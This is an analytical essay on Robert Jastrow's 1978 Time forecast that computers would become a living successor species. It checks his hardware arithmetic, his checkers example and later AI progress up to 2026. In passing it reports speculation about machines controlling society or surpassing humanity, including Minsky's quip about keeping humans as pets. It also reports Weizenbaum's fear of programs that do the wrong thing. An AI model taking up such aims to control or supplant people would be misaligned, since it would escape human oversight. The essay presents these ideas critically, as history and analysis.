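# Robert Jastrow's 1978 Time essay "Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's"

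## What did Jastrow claim in the essay?

*Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's* is an essay of about a thousand words on the future of computers that the American physicist and astronomer Robert Jastrow wrote for Time magazine in February 1978. Jastrow expected silicon machines to begin matching the human brain in the 1990s. He thought people and computers would then work as partners for a time, and that a new and more intelligent species, probably made of silicon, would arise after that.

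Jastrow was 52 and well known when the essay appeared. He had trained as a nuclear physicist at Columbia University and joined NASA in October 1958, the month it was founded. In 1961 he set up its Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York, which he ran until 1981, according to NASA's *Dr. Robert Jastrow, 1925-2008* (2008). He also commented regularly on science on television and wrote popular books on astronomy, most recently *Until the Sun Dies*, which the New York State Literary Tree's *Robert Jastrow* dates to 1977. In the obituary *Robert Jastrow*, Albert Arking (2008) attributed all this public work to his belief that researchers owe their results to the people who pay for them. Jastrow knew computers as a user. Time's note above the essay mentions their "daily role in his work". NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had owned two very large IBM machines since 1968, and astrophysicists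 used one of them to model the universe, according to the IT History Society. Neither NASA nor Arking lists any research by Jastrow on computer design or on evolution.

The essay belongs to "The Computer Society", the cover story of Time's 20 February 1978 issue, which Time announced as a 15-page special section. Time's online copy of the essay is undated, so this attribution is based on matching content. The section's lead article, *The Age of Miracle Chips*, ends with a promise to look far ahead to a time when the distinction between man and computer "may begin to blur", which is Jastrow's subject.

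Most of Time's readers had never seen a silicon chip, so *The Age of Miracle Chips* described it as a flat fleck a quarter of an inch square, made mostly of the same element as sand, with the calculating power of a room-sized computer from 25 years earlier. Jastrow measured progress in computer generations, each lasting seven or eight years and about ten times more capable than the last. Each generation used a new hardware technology: first vacuum tubes, then transistors, then simple integrated circuits, then the chips of 1978.

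### From imitation to life

Jastrow wrote that the best computers could already learn by experience, follow an argument, ask pertinent questions, write pleasing poetry and music, and hold "somewhat distracted conversations" in which the human partner didn't notice they were talking to a machine. He compared such a computer to an "electronic monkey". He predicted that as the machines grew more complex, the imitation would improve and the line between original and copy would blur. In "another 15 years or so", after two more computer generations, he thought we would see the computer as "an emergent form of life".

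That is a large conclusion to draw from better imitation, and Jastrow offered no test for what counts as alive. But he seems to have meant the phrase literally. In an interview with Penthouse that year, partly reposted by the blog Afflictor as *I Say That Computers, As We Call Them...*, he used nearly the same words and added that silicon has an advantage over carbon in being "relatively invulnerable to damage".

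Jastrow answered only one objection, that computers lack the drives and emotions of living creatures. He replied, without addressing emotions, that a programmer can add a drive where it is useful, much as nature gave our ancestors drives to help them survive. His evidence was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, had begun working on in the 1950s. As Jastrow told the story, Samuel taught two IBM computers the game and they practised against each other, but they learned slowly. Samuel then "programmed in the will to win" by forcing the machines to think out more moves in advance when they were losing. After that they learned very quickly. One of them beat Samuel, then beat a champion who had not lost to a human opponent in eight years.

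### The checkers example

Samuel had already published the details in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). His program looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting board with a weighted sum of features such as the balance of pieces and freedom of movement. It then chose the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent would always reply so as to push the score down. It learned by adjusting the weights. Jastrow's two computers were a single program playing both sides, as Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost a few times, usually three, the program made a drastic change to Alpha's scoring, on the assumption that the scoring had gone wrong.

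The nearest thing in the paper to a will to win is what Samuel called "a sense of direction". Two kings against one is almost always a won position, but every available move still leads to a win sooner or later. Every move therefore gets the same score, and the program may move its kings back and forth without ever finishing. To fix this, Samuel slightly reduced the size of each score for every move between the present board and the future one. The program then ranks a near win above a distant one and a distant loss above a near one, so it goes straight for the win when it is ahead and stalls when it is behind. Several of Samuel's early attempts at machine learning failed because they lacked this sense of direction, so Jastrow's point had a real basis.

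Jastrow had the mechanism wrong, though, at least for the 1959 program. How far that program looked ahead depended mainly on whether captures or exchanges were pending. Beyond a depth of eleven moves, it stopped searching early if one side was more than two kings ahead, to save time on games that were effectively decided. This is nearly the opposite of trying harder when losing. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel (1967) listed the earlier program's inability to alter its mode of play to suit the tactical situation among its "most glaring defects". He also reported some progress on this, so a later version may have come closer to Jastrow's description.

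Another detail of the 1959 paper would have supported Jastrow better. Samuel set by hand the rule that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent. He pointed out that if the sign of that one term is reversed, the program plays to give its pieces away and gets better at it with practice. So a programmer can easily install a goal or its opposite. Samuel did not think the result deserved to be called a will. In a passage from Science of September 1960, which Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or follow from them by the programmer's rules. Jastrow could answer that natural selection put our drives into us and we still call them ours. Samuel had anticipated something like that. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that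 the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Jastrow's remark about nature programming our ancestors puts him close to the second position, but he did not argue for it in Time.

It is believable that the program beat Samuel, but not very impressive. Samuel claimed in 1959 that a computer could learn to outplay the author of its program in eight or ten hours of machine time, and in 1967 he described himself as "not a very good checker player".

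The champion was Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut, who lost one game to the program in 1962. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account of the game by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later built the much stronger checkers program Chinook. IBM had billed Nealey as a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. Schaeffer found that Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966 and had apparently earned his reputation against local opponents. The game was even until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved his last man off the back row and allowed the program to get a king. Nine moves later the program also blundered, but Nealey missed the chance to draw and soon conceded. Jastrow's figure of eight years probably comes from Nealey's comment on the game that he had not met such competition in an endgame from any human being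 since 1954, "when I lost my last game".

Jastrow left out the program's later results. Nealey won one game and drew five in a postal rematch the next year. Samuel reported that in 1965 the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four of his postal games against the program and drew one hurried game in person. In 1966 the program lost all eight games it played against Hellman and his challenger Derek Oldbury. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls Nealey a "self-described" master and the program's later record mixed. Samuel was harsher in an unpublished 1983 draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. He wrote that even players below master strength had found ways to lead the program into positions it handled very badly, and that its improvement was "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the method.

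Many others made the same mistake as Jastrow. Schaeffer collected similar statements, including one in the February 1978 issue of the magazine Horizon, from the same month as the essay, that computers had long been unbeatable at checkers. The program Chinook did not win the world title until 1994, when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew from their match because of ill health. In 1978 the example could support only the modest claim that a programmer can give a machine a goal and that a clear goal helps it learn.

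### The partnership

Jastrow also compared the brain with the computer. He wrote that the brain has a "wiring defect" that keeps it from absorbing several streams of information at once and acting on them quickly, and that computers often do better in a crisis. He argued that the comparison would only get worse for people, because computer power was growing tenfold every eight years by his reckoning, while the brain had not changed in gross size for 100,000 years and a skull of fixed size holds only so much wiring. He predicted that in the 1990s the sixth generation of computers would "begin to match" the brain in compactness and reasoning power.

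Jastrow took his account of what happens next from John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Kemeny had set up a computing system there that students could use as freely as the library, and Time's *Pushbutton Power* reported that more than 96% of that year's graduating class could work with computers. Kemeny's idea was that people and computers would live in symbiosis, the biologist's term for two species living in close dependence on each other. In Jastrow's paraphrase, people will supply the computer with electricity and spare parts and see to its reproduction. In return, the computer, "a new form of life dedicated to pure thought", will look after our social and economic needs. Jastrow was probably using the word "life" loosely, since this computer can neither feed itself nor reproduce without people.

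According to Jastrow, Kemeny saw symbiosis as the "ultimate relation" between man and computer, but Jastrow himself thought it would be temporary. "The partnership will not last very long," he wrote. His reason was again the difference in pace, since he saw no natural limit to computer intelligence, while human evolution was "a nearly finished chapter". But if each partner depends completely on the other, a growing gap in intelligence does not by itself end the dependence. The machines would first need to run their own power stations and build their own successors, and Jastrow did not explain when or how they would come to do so. He also did not say what would become of humans, and the essay neither predicts a revolt of the machines nor advises on preventing one.

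Jastrow argued from evolution that a new species will arise out of man and surpass him, as he surpassed *Homo erectus*. He wrote that only a "carbon-chemistry chauvinist" would assume the new species must be flesh and blood, and that it is "more likely to be made of silicon". The argument leans heavily on the words "arise out of", because man descended from *Homo erectus* by reproduction, whereas computers are manufactured. A few lines earlier, Jastrow had prepared for this comparison by calling the computer the child of man's brain "rather than his loins".

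### Fifteen years or a million

Jastrow predicted that computers would be an emergent form of life in about 15 years. He also wrote that the new species would take "about a million years" to evolve, a figure he drew from the history of life. These two predictions are hard to reconcile. He credited life on other planets with a head start of a billion years or more.

Jastrow's estimate that the new species will take a million years to emerge is hard to square with his other claims. If computing power grows tenfold every eight years, a machine that equals the brain in 1995 would be ten billion times more powerful by 2075, and a million years would allow 125,000 such tenfold increases. If computer intelligence has no natural limit in sight, it is hard to see why the new species would take so long. A million years suits creatures that change by natural selection over many thousands of lifetimes,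 but Jastrow's main point about silicon was that it escapes that pace. He also wrote that the partnership between humans and computers "will not last very long," which is hard to reconcile with a million years except on a geological timescale.

One could reconcile Jastrow's timescales by assuming that computers come to life in the 1990s and a mature successor species follows much later, but this leaves almost the entire million years unexplained. More probably, he included the figure to support the argument that follows it. Jastrow wrote that most planets in the universe are billions of years older than the earth, so the life on them, if life is common, went through the coming change long ago. He added that a billion years ago the highest form of life on earth was a worm, and that these older beings must be as different from us as we are from such creatures. This argument works with any figure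 far below a billion years, whether 15 or a million, but the forecast for the earth remains unclear. Readers in 1978 could not have learned from it whether their grandchildren would meet the successor species or whether nobody they could imagine ever would.

### A reply to *I Love Lucy*

Jastrow ended by predicting that a message from space would reach us in another 15 or 20 years, which means between 1993 and 1998. Television signals travel outward from the earth at the speed of light, and by his count old *I Love Lucy* and *Tonight* shows had already passed some 50 sunlike stars. "Our neighbors know we are here," he wrote. He asked readers not to be surprised if the sender resembled Artoo Detoo, the robot from *Star Wars*.

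The light-travel arithmetic works. *I Love Lucy* went on the air in October 1951, so by February 1978 the first episode was a little over 26 light-years away. An immediate answer from a star *d* light-years away would arrive 2*d* years after the broadcast, because the signal takes *d* years each way. For the answer to arrive between early 1993 and early 1998, the star must be between about 21 and 23 light-years away, which is inside the bubble. But an immediate answer from within 13 light-years would have arrived before the essay appeared. If the 50 stars fill the bubble evenly, about six of them are that close, because a sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume. Immediate answers from about 28 more would arrive by 1998, and from the rest by 2004.

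The rest of the prediction is assumption. At least one of those 50 stars must have a planet whose inhabitants own a receiver good enough to pick faint television signals out of the noise, and they must choose to reply immediately by radio. A few paragraphs earlier, Jastrow carefully presented the abundance of life as an assumption, but here he takes it for granted that someone nearby exists and is watching. Even if life is common across the universe, it may not have appeared around any of the nearest 50 suitable stars, let alone developed radio technology.

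No reply came by 1998, and astronomers have confirmed no message from another civilisation since. By the end of 2026, the first *I Love Lucy* broadcast will have travelled 75 light-years, so any civilisation within about 37 light-years will have had time to respond. The lack of a reply is evidence against Jastrow's confident view about nearby civilisations, though 50 stars are far too few to settle whether life is common. His argument about computers does not depend on whether extraterrestrial life exists.

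## How did Jastrow arrive at the 1990s, and how did the forecast turn out?

In Time, Jastrow gave a rate of growth, tenfold every eight years since 1946, and predicted that machines would begin to match the brain in the 1990s. He did not show how he got the date from the rate. The calculation is in "Post-Human Intelligence", which he had published in Natural History magazine in the summer of 1977. People's Computer Company (1978), a Californian non-profit with a magazine for computer hobbyists, reprinted an excerpt from that article a few months after the Time essay.

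### The brain against a machine of 1973

Jastrow compared the brain with a large fourth-generation computer that his institute had introduced in 1973. The computer held a few million items of immediately accessible information in its memory, used about 100,000 watts and filled hundreds of cubic feet. By his figures, an average brain holds between 10 billion and 100 billion items in a tenth of a cubic foot and runs on 25 watts.

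Jastrow then imagined enlarging the computer until its memory equalled the brain's. The enlarged machine would need a billion watts, half the output of the Grand Coulee Dam. It would fill most of the Empire State Building and cost about $10 billion. A billion watts is 10,000 times the original machine's 100,000, so he was assuming that the brain's memory was about 10,000 times larger than the computer's, for example 30 billion items compared with 3 million.

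To close the gap, he used the tenfold rule, a factor of ten for each computer generation. He dated the first four generations to 1950, 1958, 1966 and 1973, and expected the fifth in about 1981. He called the record "clear", but it covered only three steps, and he stated a factor of ten for only two of them. Two more generations after 1981 lead to about 1997. By then he expected a desk-sized machine with the memory capacity of the brain and "some of the thinking power". After another generation or two, he expected a "quasi-human intelligence" to fit into a suitcase.

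The tenfold rule alone does not bring memory up to Jastrow's figures for the brain by 1997. Growing tenfold every eight years means doubling every 2.4 years. The three eight-year generations between 1973 and 1997 would increase memory a thousandfold, from 3 million items to 3 billion. That is less than a third of Jastrow's lower figure for the brain and 3% of his upper one.

Jastrow seems to have made up the difference with a single device, bubble memory, which stores data as tiny magnetized spots in a thin film. He expected it to be a thousand times more compact than its predecessors. A machine with the brain's memory would then shrink in one generation from a skyscraper of a few million cubic feet to a suite of offices of a few thousand, whereas the rule allows only a factor of ten. Two ordinary generations would shrink it by another factor of 100, to a few tens of cubic feet, which is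 about the size of a desk. So the 1997 date follows from his figures, but only if bubble memory turns out as compact as he expected.

In Time, Jastrow expected the sixth generation of computers to match the human brain. The dates in the 1977 article make that the seventh generation, but both versions put the match in the 1990s.

### How far the date moves

Without the help from bubble memory, the date follows from a short formula. If a machine holds 3 million items in 1973 and capacity grows tenfold every *T* years, it reaches a brain of *B* items in the year

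1973 + *T* × log₁₀(*B* / 3,000,000).

| Items in the brain | Gap to the 1973 machine | Tenfold every 7 years | Tenfold every 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion (Jastrow's lower figure) | 3,300 times | 1998 | 2001 |
| 100 billion (his upper figure) | 33,000 times | 2005 | 2009 |
| 100 trillion (one item per synapse) | 33 million times | 2026 | 2033 |

The last row replaces Jastrow's figure with a count of synapses, the connections between brain cells. He had good reason to count synapses himself, since he wrote that some brain cells connect directly to as many as 100,000 others and that these connections explain much of the brain's power. But his 10 to 100 billion items look more like a count of cells. Hans Moravec (1978), of Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Lab, put the number of neurons at 40 billion in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*. With 2,500 connections each,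 that makes 100 trillion connections, which is also a common round figure today.

Because the forecast assumes exponential growth, each factor of ten in the brain estimate moves the date by only seven or eight years. But plausible brain estimates vary enormously. Jastrow also never defined an "item", which could mean a binary digit, a character or a whole number, and that choice alone can move the date by a decade or more.

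The 2026 in the last row is not evidence that the forecast was right, because nobody has shown that one synapse corresponds to one item of computer memory, and the formula's growth rate also turned out to be wrong.

### The same argument with speed instead of memory

Moravec's essay dates from the same year as Jastrow's, and he also argued from hardware. He started from the PDP-10, a computer that many AI researchers used, which carried out a million instructions per second. To compare it with a brain, he defined a device's power as log₂*N* / *t* bits per second, where *N* is the number of equally likely states it can move to at each step and *t* is the length of a step in seconds. This gave about 10 million bits per second for the PDP-10, after some adjustments, and 40 trillion for 40 billion neurons that can each switch a thousand times a second. The ratio is 4 million, which Moravec rounded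 to "about a million".

Moravec checked this estimate against vision. He estimated that the visual cortex does the equivalent of 10,000 simple retinal operations per second, while a good program on a typical computer needed two minutes for one. He converted 10,000 per second to 3 million per hour, when it is 36 million, and concluded that the programs were 100,000 times too slow. With the correct figure, they were 1.2 million times too slow for vision and, because he took the visual cortex to be a tenth of the brain, about 12 million times too slow for the whole brain. That is still within a factor of three of his other estimate. He assumed that the cost of computing falls tenfold every five years, so the 12-fold correction delays his date by only about five years.

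In 1978, $10 million bought a scientific computer more than 100 times as fast as a PDP-10. Moravec estimated that 10,000 of these, with the right program, would be as intelligent as a human. They would cost $100 billion, but he expected the price to fall to $10 million in 20 years. Jastrow had also found a 10,000-fold gap between the brain and a large computer, but the agreement is mostly luck because the two men were measuring different things. Jastrow wrote that the latest machines did sums a hundred million times faster than the brain, while Moravec wrote that a typical computer was a million times less powerful than the brain. These claims seem to conflict because Jastrow was counting additions and Moravec was counting neurons switching. "Computer power" has no single meaning that would settle when a machine equals a brain.

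Moravec was more careful than Jastrow in treating programming as a separate hurdle. He called its timing controversial, and his readers would have known that a powerful enough computer might exist for years before anyone knew how to program it. He also gave a later date, 2010, for "truly smart machines", but his argument for it was weak. He reasoned that evolution had taken about 300 million years for each of three steps from the first neuron to humans. Technology had gone from electronic switching in 1920 to computers in 1950 and semi-intelligent machines in 1980, so the next step should take another 30 years. But technology need not advance at regular intervals just because evolution did.

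### Hardware since 1978

Jastrow wrote that the fifth generation would use "such esoteric devices as bubble memories and Josephson junctions". A Josephson junction is a superconducting switch that works a few degrees above absolute zero. Moravec listed both devices too, and said the junction could switch up to a thousand times faster than existing semiconductors. Neither device became the basis of a computer generation, and the computers of the 1980s and 1990s ran on denser silicon chips instead. Bubble memory went on sale, but hard disks and ordinary memory chips improved so quickly that it survived only in niches. IBM gave up its attempt to build a Josephson computer in 1983.

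Growth continued anyway, and faster than Jastrow expected. By Moravec's figures, a top scientific computer in 1978 ran more than 100 million instructions per second. The current leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflops, or 2.198 billion billion calculations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is about 22 billion times as many, whereas the tenfold rule gives a factor of one million over the same 48 years. The actual pace was tenfold every 4.6 years.

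This comparison is rough, because an instruction on a 1978 machine is not the same unit as a calculation in the modern test, and LineShine has nearly 14 million processor cores and surely cost far more than $10 million. But even if we divide its speed by 100 to allow for the bigger budget, the gain is still a factor of 220 million, so Jastrow was much too cautious about hardware.

The pace has also become uneven. The Chinese journalist 翁 (2026) reported in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that the combined performance of the world's 500 top supercomputers grew by only 4.4% over the previous six months. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about 27 years. The same article cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the AI computing power added worldwide each quarter is growing 2.5-fold per year, or tenfold in two and a half years. Much of the new hardware now goes to AI data centers instead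 of scientific machines. Jastrow had in mind progress in single computers, which Epoch's figure doesn't measure because it partly reflects how many chips companies are buying.

The table's apparently correct date of 2026 depends on combining a modern brain estimate with a growth rate from 1977 that was too low. With the faster growth rate, a tenfold gain every 4.6 years, computers would match even the 100-trillion-item brain in about 2008.

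Ordinary desktop computers provide a more direct test of Jastrow's desk-sized machine. By the early 2010s, they had around 10 billion bytes of working memory. If an item is a byte, they had reached his lower figure for the brain, roughly 15 years late. They were good for spreadsheets and video but did not have humanlike intelligence.

### What memory and speed leave out

Jastrow knew that a large memory would have to be filled before it was useful. In the 1977 article he wrote that "programmer-tutors" would spend perhaps twenty years with each machine, first loading it with knowledge and basic skills and then setting it graded exercises. By the end, its mind would resemble that of a highly trained Ph.D. with little experience but strong reasoning power. If the hardware arrived in 1997, the first machine would finish this training in about 2017, which is hard to reconcile with his claim in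 the same article that we would live in symbiosis with these machines at the beginning of the twenty-first century. He left the tutoring out of the Time essay. Jastrow overlooked that once one machine has learned something, its owners can copy the result to others instead of teaching each one.

Jastrow also had a theory about reasoning, in which he compared computer memory to a set of unconnected pigeonholes. He said that a brain cell, by contrast, passes a request on to thousands of others, which brings up many associations. His solution was a chip that combined memory and "thinking circuits", so that each memory cell could send inquiries to its neighbors. Mainstream computers still largely keep memory and arithmetic separate. The associations came instead from software called neural networks, programs whose many adjustable numbers both store what the network has learned and determine how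 it responds.

Developers set those numbers by training, and Jastrow's forecast leaves out the computation this takes. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If hardware had grown only at Jastrow's rate from the 100 million instructions per second of 1978, a top machine would now manage 100 trillion per second and need about 32,000 years for 10²⁶ operations. LineShine, at its test speed, would need under a year and a half. Real training runs use many specialized chips at once, but the comparison shows how Jastrow could underestimate hardware growth and still expect machine intelligence too early. He assumed that a machine with the brain's capacity would be nearly enough, but the method that worked needed far more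 computing than his rule would have supplied by now.

Better methods matter at least as much as faster machines. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has seen figures that most outsiders have not. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do.

Outsiders can run smaller tests, as Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public training texts from the same years, and measured how much less computation the newer designs and texts required for the same results. Better data gave a 12-fold saving and better model designs a 3.7-fold one. If the two savings multiply, the total gain over six years is 44-fold, compared with less than sixfold under the tenfold rule. Their largest runs used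 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and they scored the models on fairly easy questions, so the exact numbers may not carry over to the leading models.

Jastrow had reason to consider hardware, because its growth made some of the software progress possible. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little or even hurt in small training runs and are useful only in large ones. Nobody could have discovered their value on a 1978 machine. Moravec had similarly complained that researchers couldn't run many critical experiments because their computers were too small and slow. The contributions of hardware and software therefore can't be cleanly separated.

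### The forecast in 2026

Jastrow predicted that by the 1990s "ultra-intelligent machines" would work in partnership with our best minds on all the serious problems of the day. A good part of this has come true, about 30 years late. For example, in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, which people had failed to settle since Paul Erdős proposed it in 1946. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

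The partnership is also visible in everyday technical work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that AI agents can delegate hours of work to other agents. An eightfold change is too large to dismiss, even though lines of code are a poor measure of value and Anthropic is describing its own product.

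The nonprofit evaluator METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that models can do. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours. At this rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year, whereas Jastrow's rate was tenfold in eight years.

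The doubling time in METR's trend is more reliable than the task lengths in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's method and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

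Models do worse where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Jastrow anticipated this pattern fairly well. He expected machines to bring "brute reasoning power" to the partnership and people to bring intuition, and in 1977 he described a mind with strong reasoning and limited experience. That description roughly fits a system that can settle an Erdős problem but cannot design a useful evaluation.

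It also means there is no particular year in which machines matched the brain. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay from August 2026, argues that a benchmark can tell us which of two models is better but not how many times better. Memory and speed appeal to forecasters because they can be measured in units. Intelligence has no such unit, so even now nobody can place a current model on Jastrow's curve and read off its distance from a human.

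His prediction about compactness has not come true. By his dates, the suitcase-sized intelligence was due in about 2005 or 2013, but the strongest models still run in data centers. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can use 700 watts, which is 28 times Jastrow's figure for the brain, and a large model needs several of these chips. The complete mutual dependence that he took from Kemeny has not arrived either, because people rely more and more on computers but would survive without them. His forecast of a successor species allows a million years, so it is too early to judge.

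## How did readers respond, and how did the idea grow into The Enchanted Loom?

Time's readers found Jastrow's forecast in a special section that was mostly cheerful about computers. One subheading read that the computer revolution might make people "wiser, healthier and even happier". The lead article, *The Age of Miracle Chips*, treated computer takeovers as science fiction and traced the idea to people's fear that their own minds aren't good enough. One example was *The Tale of the Big Computer*, a novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén in which humans become what horses are today and the world runs for the benefit of computers. Jastrow predicted something similar in the same issue, but he meant it as a serious forecast and did not seem troubled by it.

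### The worries Jastrow left out

Time also reported the more practical worries of computer scientists. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had written a famous program imitating a psychotherapist, thought people's dependence on computers was already irreversible. He worried less about breakdowns, because backup systems could eventually deal with them. He was more afraid that "a computer will do what you tell it to do", which may be very different from what you had in mind. For example, a military computer with a mistaken program might fire missiles in the wrong direction or at the wrong time.

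Programming mistakes are a problem for Jastrow's claim that a programmer can give a machine whatever drive is useful. With one sign wrong, Samuel's checkers program would have searched just as thoroughly for moves that gave its pieces away. A checkers player would notice within a game or two. Mistakes would be much harder to notice in Jastrow's future computer, which was supposed to look after our social and economic needs, because people disagree about what those needs are and the results can take years to appear.

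Kemeny was worried too, which is more surprising because Jastrow credited him with the idea of symbiosis. In Kemeny's worst case, a government would own one immense system of connected computers and become Big Brother, the all-seeing dictator of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Time described keeping government computers separate from one another as the obvious precaution, though it might take a tough new kind of civil rights law. D. Raj Reddy of Carnegie-Mellon University was more afraid of private attackers, who could order other people's computers to cut off telephone and bank services. Jastrow's version of symbiosis has only two partners, man and the computer, so it doesn't address which people control the machine.

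Jastrow called the computer man's "salvation in a world of crushing complexity", but anyone who had read the lead article had good reason to doubt it.

### Two letters

The magazine printed letters about the cover story in Time's *Computer World*. Harden H. Wiedemann, writing from Geneva, was enthusiastic. He thought the rapid advance of technology would be more frightening if our "ability to change and adapt" had not got us here. Another reader couldn't see how a computer society would enrich anyone's life. This reader thought Americans already had too much leisure, and asked who would take up a sport or a hobby if a computer could do it all for them.

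No published letter about Jastrow's own essay is known, and two letters about the cover story are weak evidence of how millions of readers responded. Still, Wiedemann's argument happens to bear on Jastrow's premise that humans would fall behind because the brain had stopped growing. Wiedemann was counting on people to change what they know and how they live, which doesn't require a bigger brain. Jastrow could have replied that computers improve faster than people can learn, but in Time he wrote about the brain's size and wiring and left out the growth of human knowledge.

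### What Jastrow had already written in 1977

In his 1977 Natural History article, Jastrow attributed the boldest forecast to others. "Some futurists", he wrote, saw the difference between human and artificial intelligence as one of degree and expected machines to cross the gap around the year 2000. He only suggested that readers think before rejecting this vision. Later in the article he worked out a similar date himself, so he was probably less doubtful than he sounded. In the Time essay of February 1978, he made the prediction himself, without attributing it to futurists.

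Much of the Time essay was already in the 1977 article. The remark about how much wiring fits into a cranium of fixed size appears in both almost word for word. In the 1977 article, Jastrow also argued that evolution would not stop at the human level of intelligence, called the computers of the day "simplistic organisms", and predicted a "symbiotic union" with machines at the beginning of the twenty-first century. He may already have taken the idea of this union from Kemeny, whose book *Man and the Computer* came out in 1972.

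Jastrow dropped two passages that would have made the Time essay darker. In 1977 he had considered whether humans would die out, like 90 percent of all forms of life that have ever existed, or survive unchanged as living fossils, like the oyster. He had also ended with a forecast by Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT. As Jastrow quoted him, Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person to start educating itself, reach genius level in a few months and have incalculable power a few months after that, and he added that "if we are lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

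Life magazine had printed nearly the same words from Minsky in November 1970, but with a deadline of three to eight years. Most of that time had passed by 1977, when Jastrow wrote that such a machine would "ultimately" come into being. Minsky later said that Life had misquoted him. The disputed quotation describes a rise from average to incalculable intelligence in less than a year. In Time, less than a year after his 1977 article, Jastrow gave the new species a million years to evolve, without explaining the change.

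### The Penthouse interview

Jastrow spoke more freely in his 1978 interview with Richard Ballad of Penthouse. The month of the interview is uncertain, so it may have come before or after the Time essay.

Ballad pressed him on how a computer can be alive, and suggested the phrase "computers with delusions of grandeur". According to the excerpts on Afflictor, Jastrow answered that computers react to stimuli, think, reason and learn by experience. He conceded that they don't mate, that they don't die "unless we want them to die", and that people take care of their reproduction and their food, which is electricity. His answer is more definite than anything in the Time essay, but it's not a very good test of life. Reacting to stimuli doesn't make a thermostat alive, and bacteria live without reasoning. Feeding and reproduction, which Jastrow said people would handle for the machines, are much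 closer to what biologists look for.

He also gave a slightly different growth rate, tenfold every seven years since 1950 instead of every eight years since 1946. Both rates give a 10,000-fold gain by 1978, over 28 years at the first and 32 years at the second. They differ only a little for the near future. By 1999 the faster rate gives another factor of 1,000 and the slower one about 420.

Jastrow expected the machines of the late 1990s to resemble a new Ph.D., "very strong, very narrow, with no human wisdom". As in 1977, when he made the same comparison, he expected people to supply the intuition. But he also told Ballad that silicon entities would control and regulate the complex affairs of twenty-first-century society. A machine with no human wisdom is poorly suited to that job, and Weizenbaum's warning about literal-minded machines applies directly to it.

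In Penthouse, Jastrow also discussed emotions, which he had passed over in Time. He said silicon beings would lack human emotions, because ours evolved to help our ancestors survive on the African savanna, but they might have others. He guessed that they would enjoy something like our delight in music and art and would search for order in the universe out of curiosity. He seems to have given them an astronomer's interests. By his own checkers argument, a machine has the drives its programmers give it, and he offered no reason why a machine built to run an economy would care about order in the universe.

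Ballad asked if humans would die out like the dodo. Jastrow said that we might continue to serve the silicon brain while it served ours. But he also said the computers would triumph in the end, in the sense that "the mammals triumphed over the dinosaurs", a comparison he chose to rule out a war. It isn't very reassuring, because all the dinosaurs except the birds died out. It also fits badly with his claim in Time that the new species will arise out of man, since mammals did not descend from dinosaurs.

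### A new brain on top of the old one

*The Enchanted Loom* (Jastrow, 1983), first published in November 1981, ends a history of the brain with the forecast. The title is the physiologist Charles Sherrington's phrase for the brain as it wakes from sleep. Jastrow discusses the future at the end of the 183-page book, in chapters called "Our Brain's Successor", "The Thinking Computer" and "An End and a Beginning". The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in April 1982, wrote that the part on computers took up under thirty pages. He also quoted several sentences on humanity's "still more intelligent successor" that are nearly identical to ones in the 1977 article.

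Jastrow drew a new prediction from his account of how the brain evolved. In that account, a fish's brain has separate compartments for smell, vision and balance. Reptiles inherited this plan, along with a command post between the smell and vision compartments that held the instincts for food, sex and fight or flight. Mammals kept these instincts and added parental care. The early mammals were active at night and relied on smell, so their smell compartment grew. After the dinosaurs disappeared, mammals moved into the daylight, and new circuits for vision enlarged the same part of the brain further. In humans, its outer layer, the cerebral cortex, grew until it completely enclosed the older brain.

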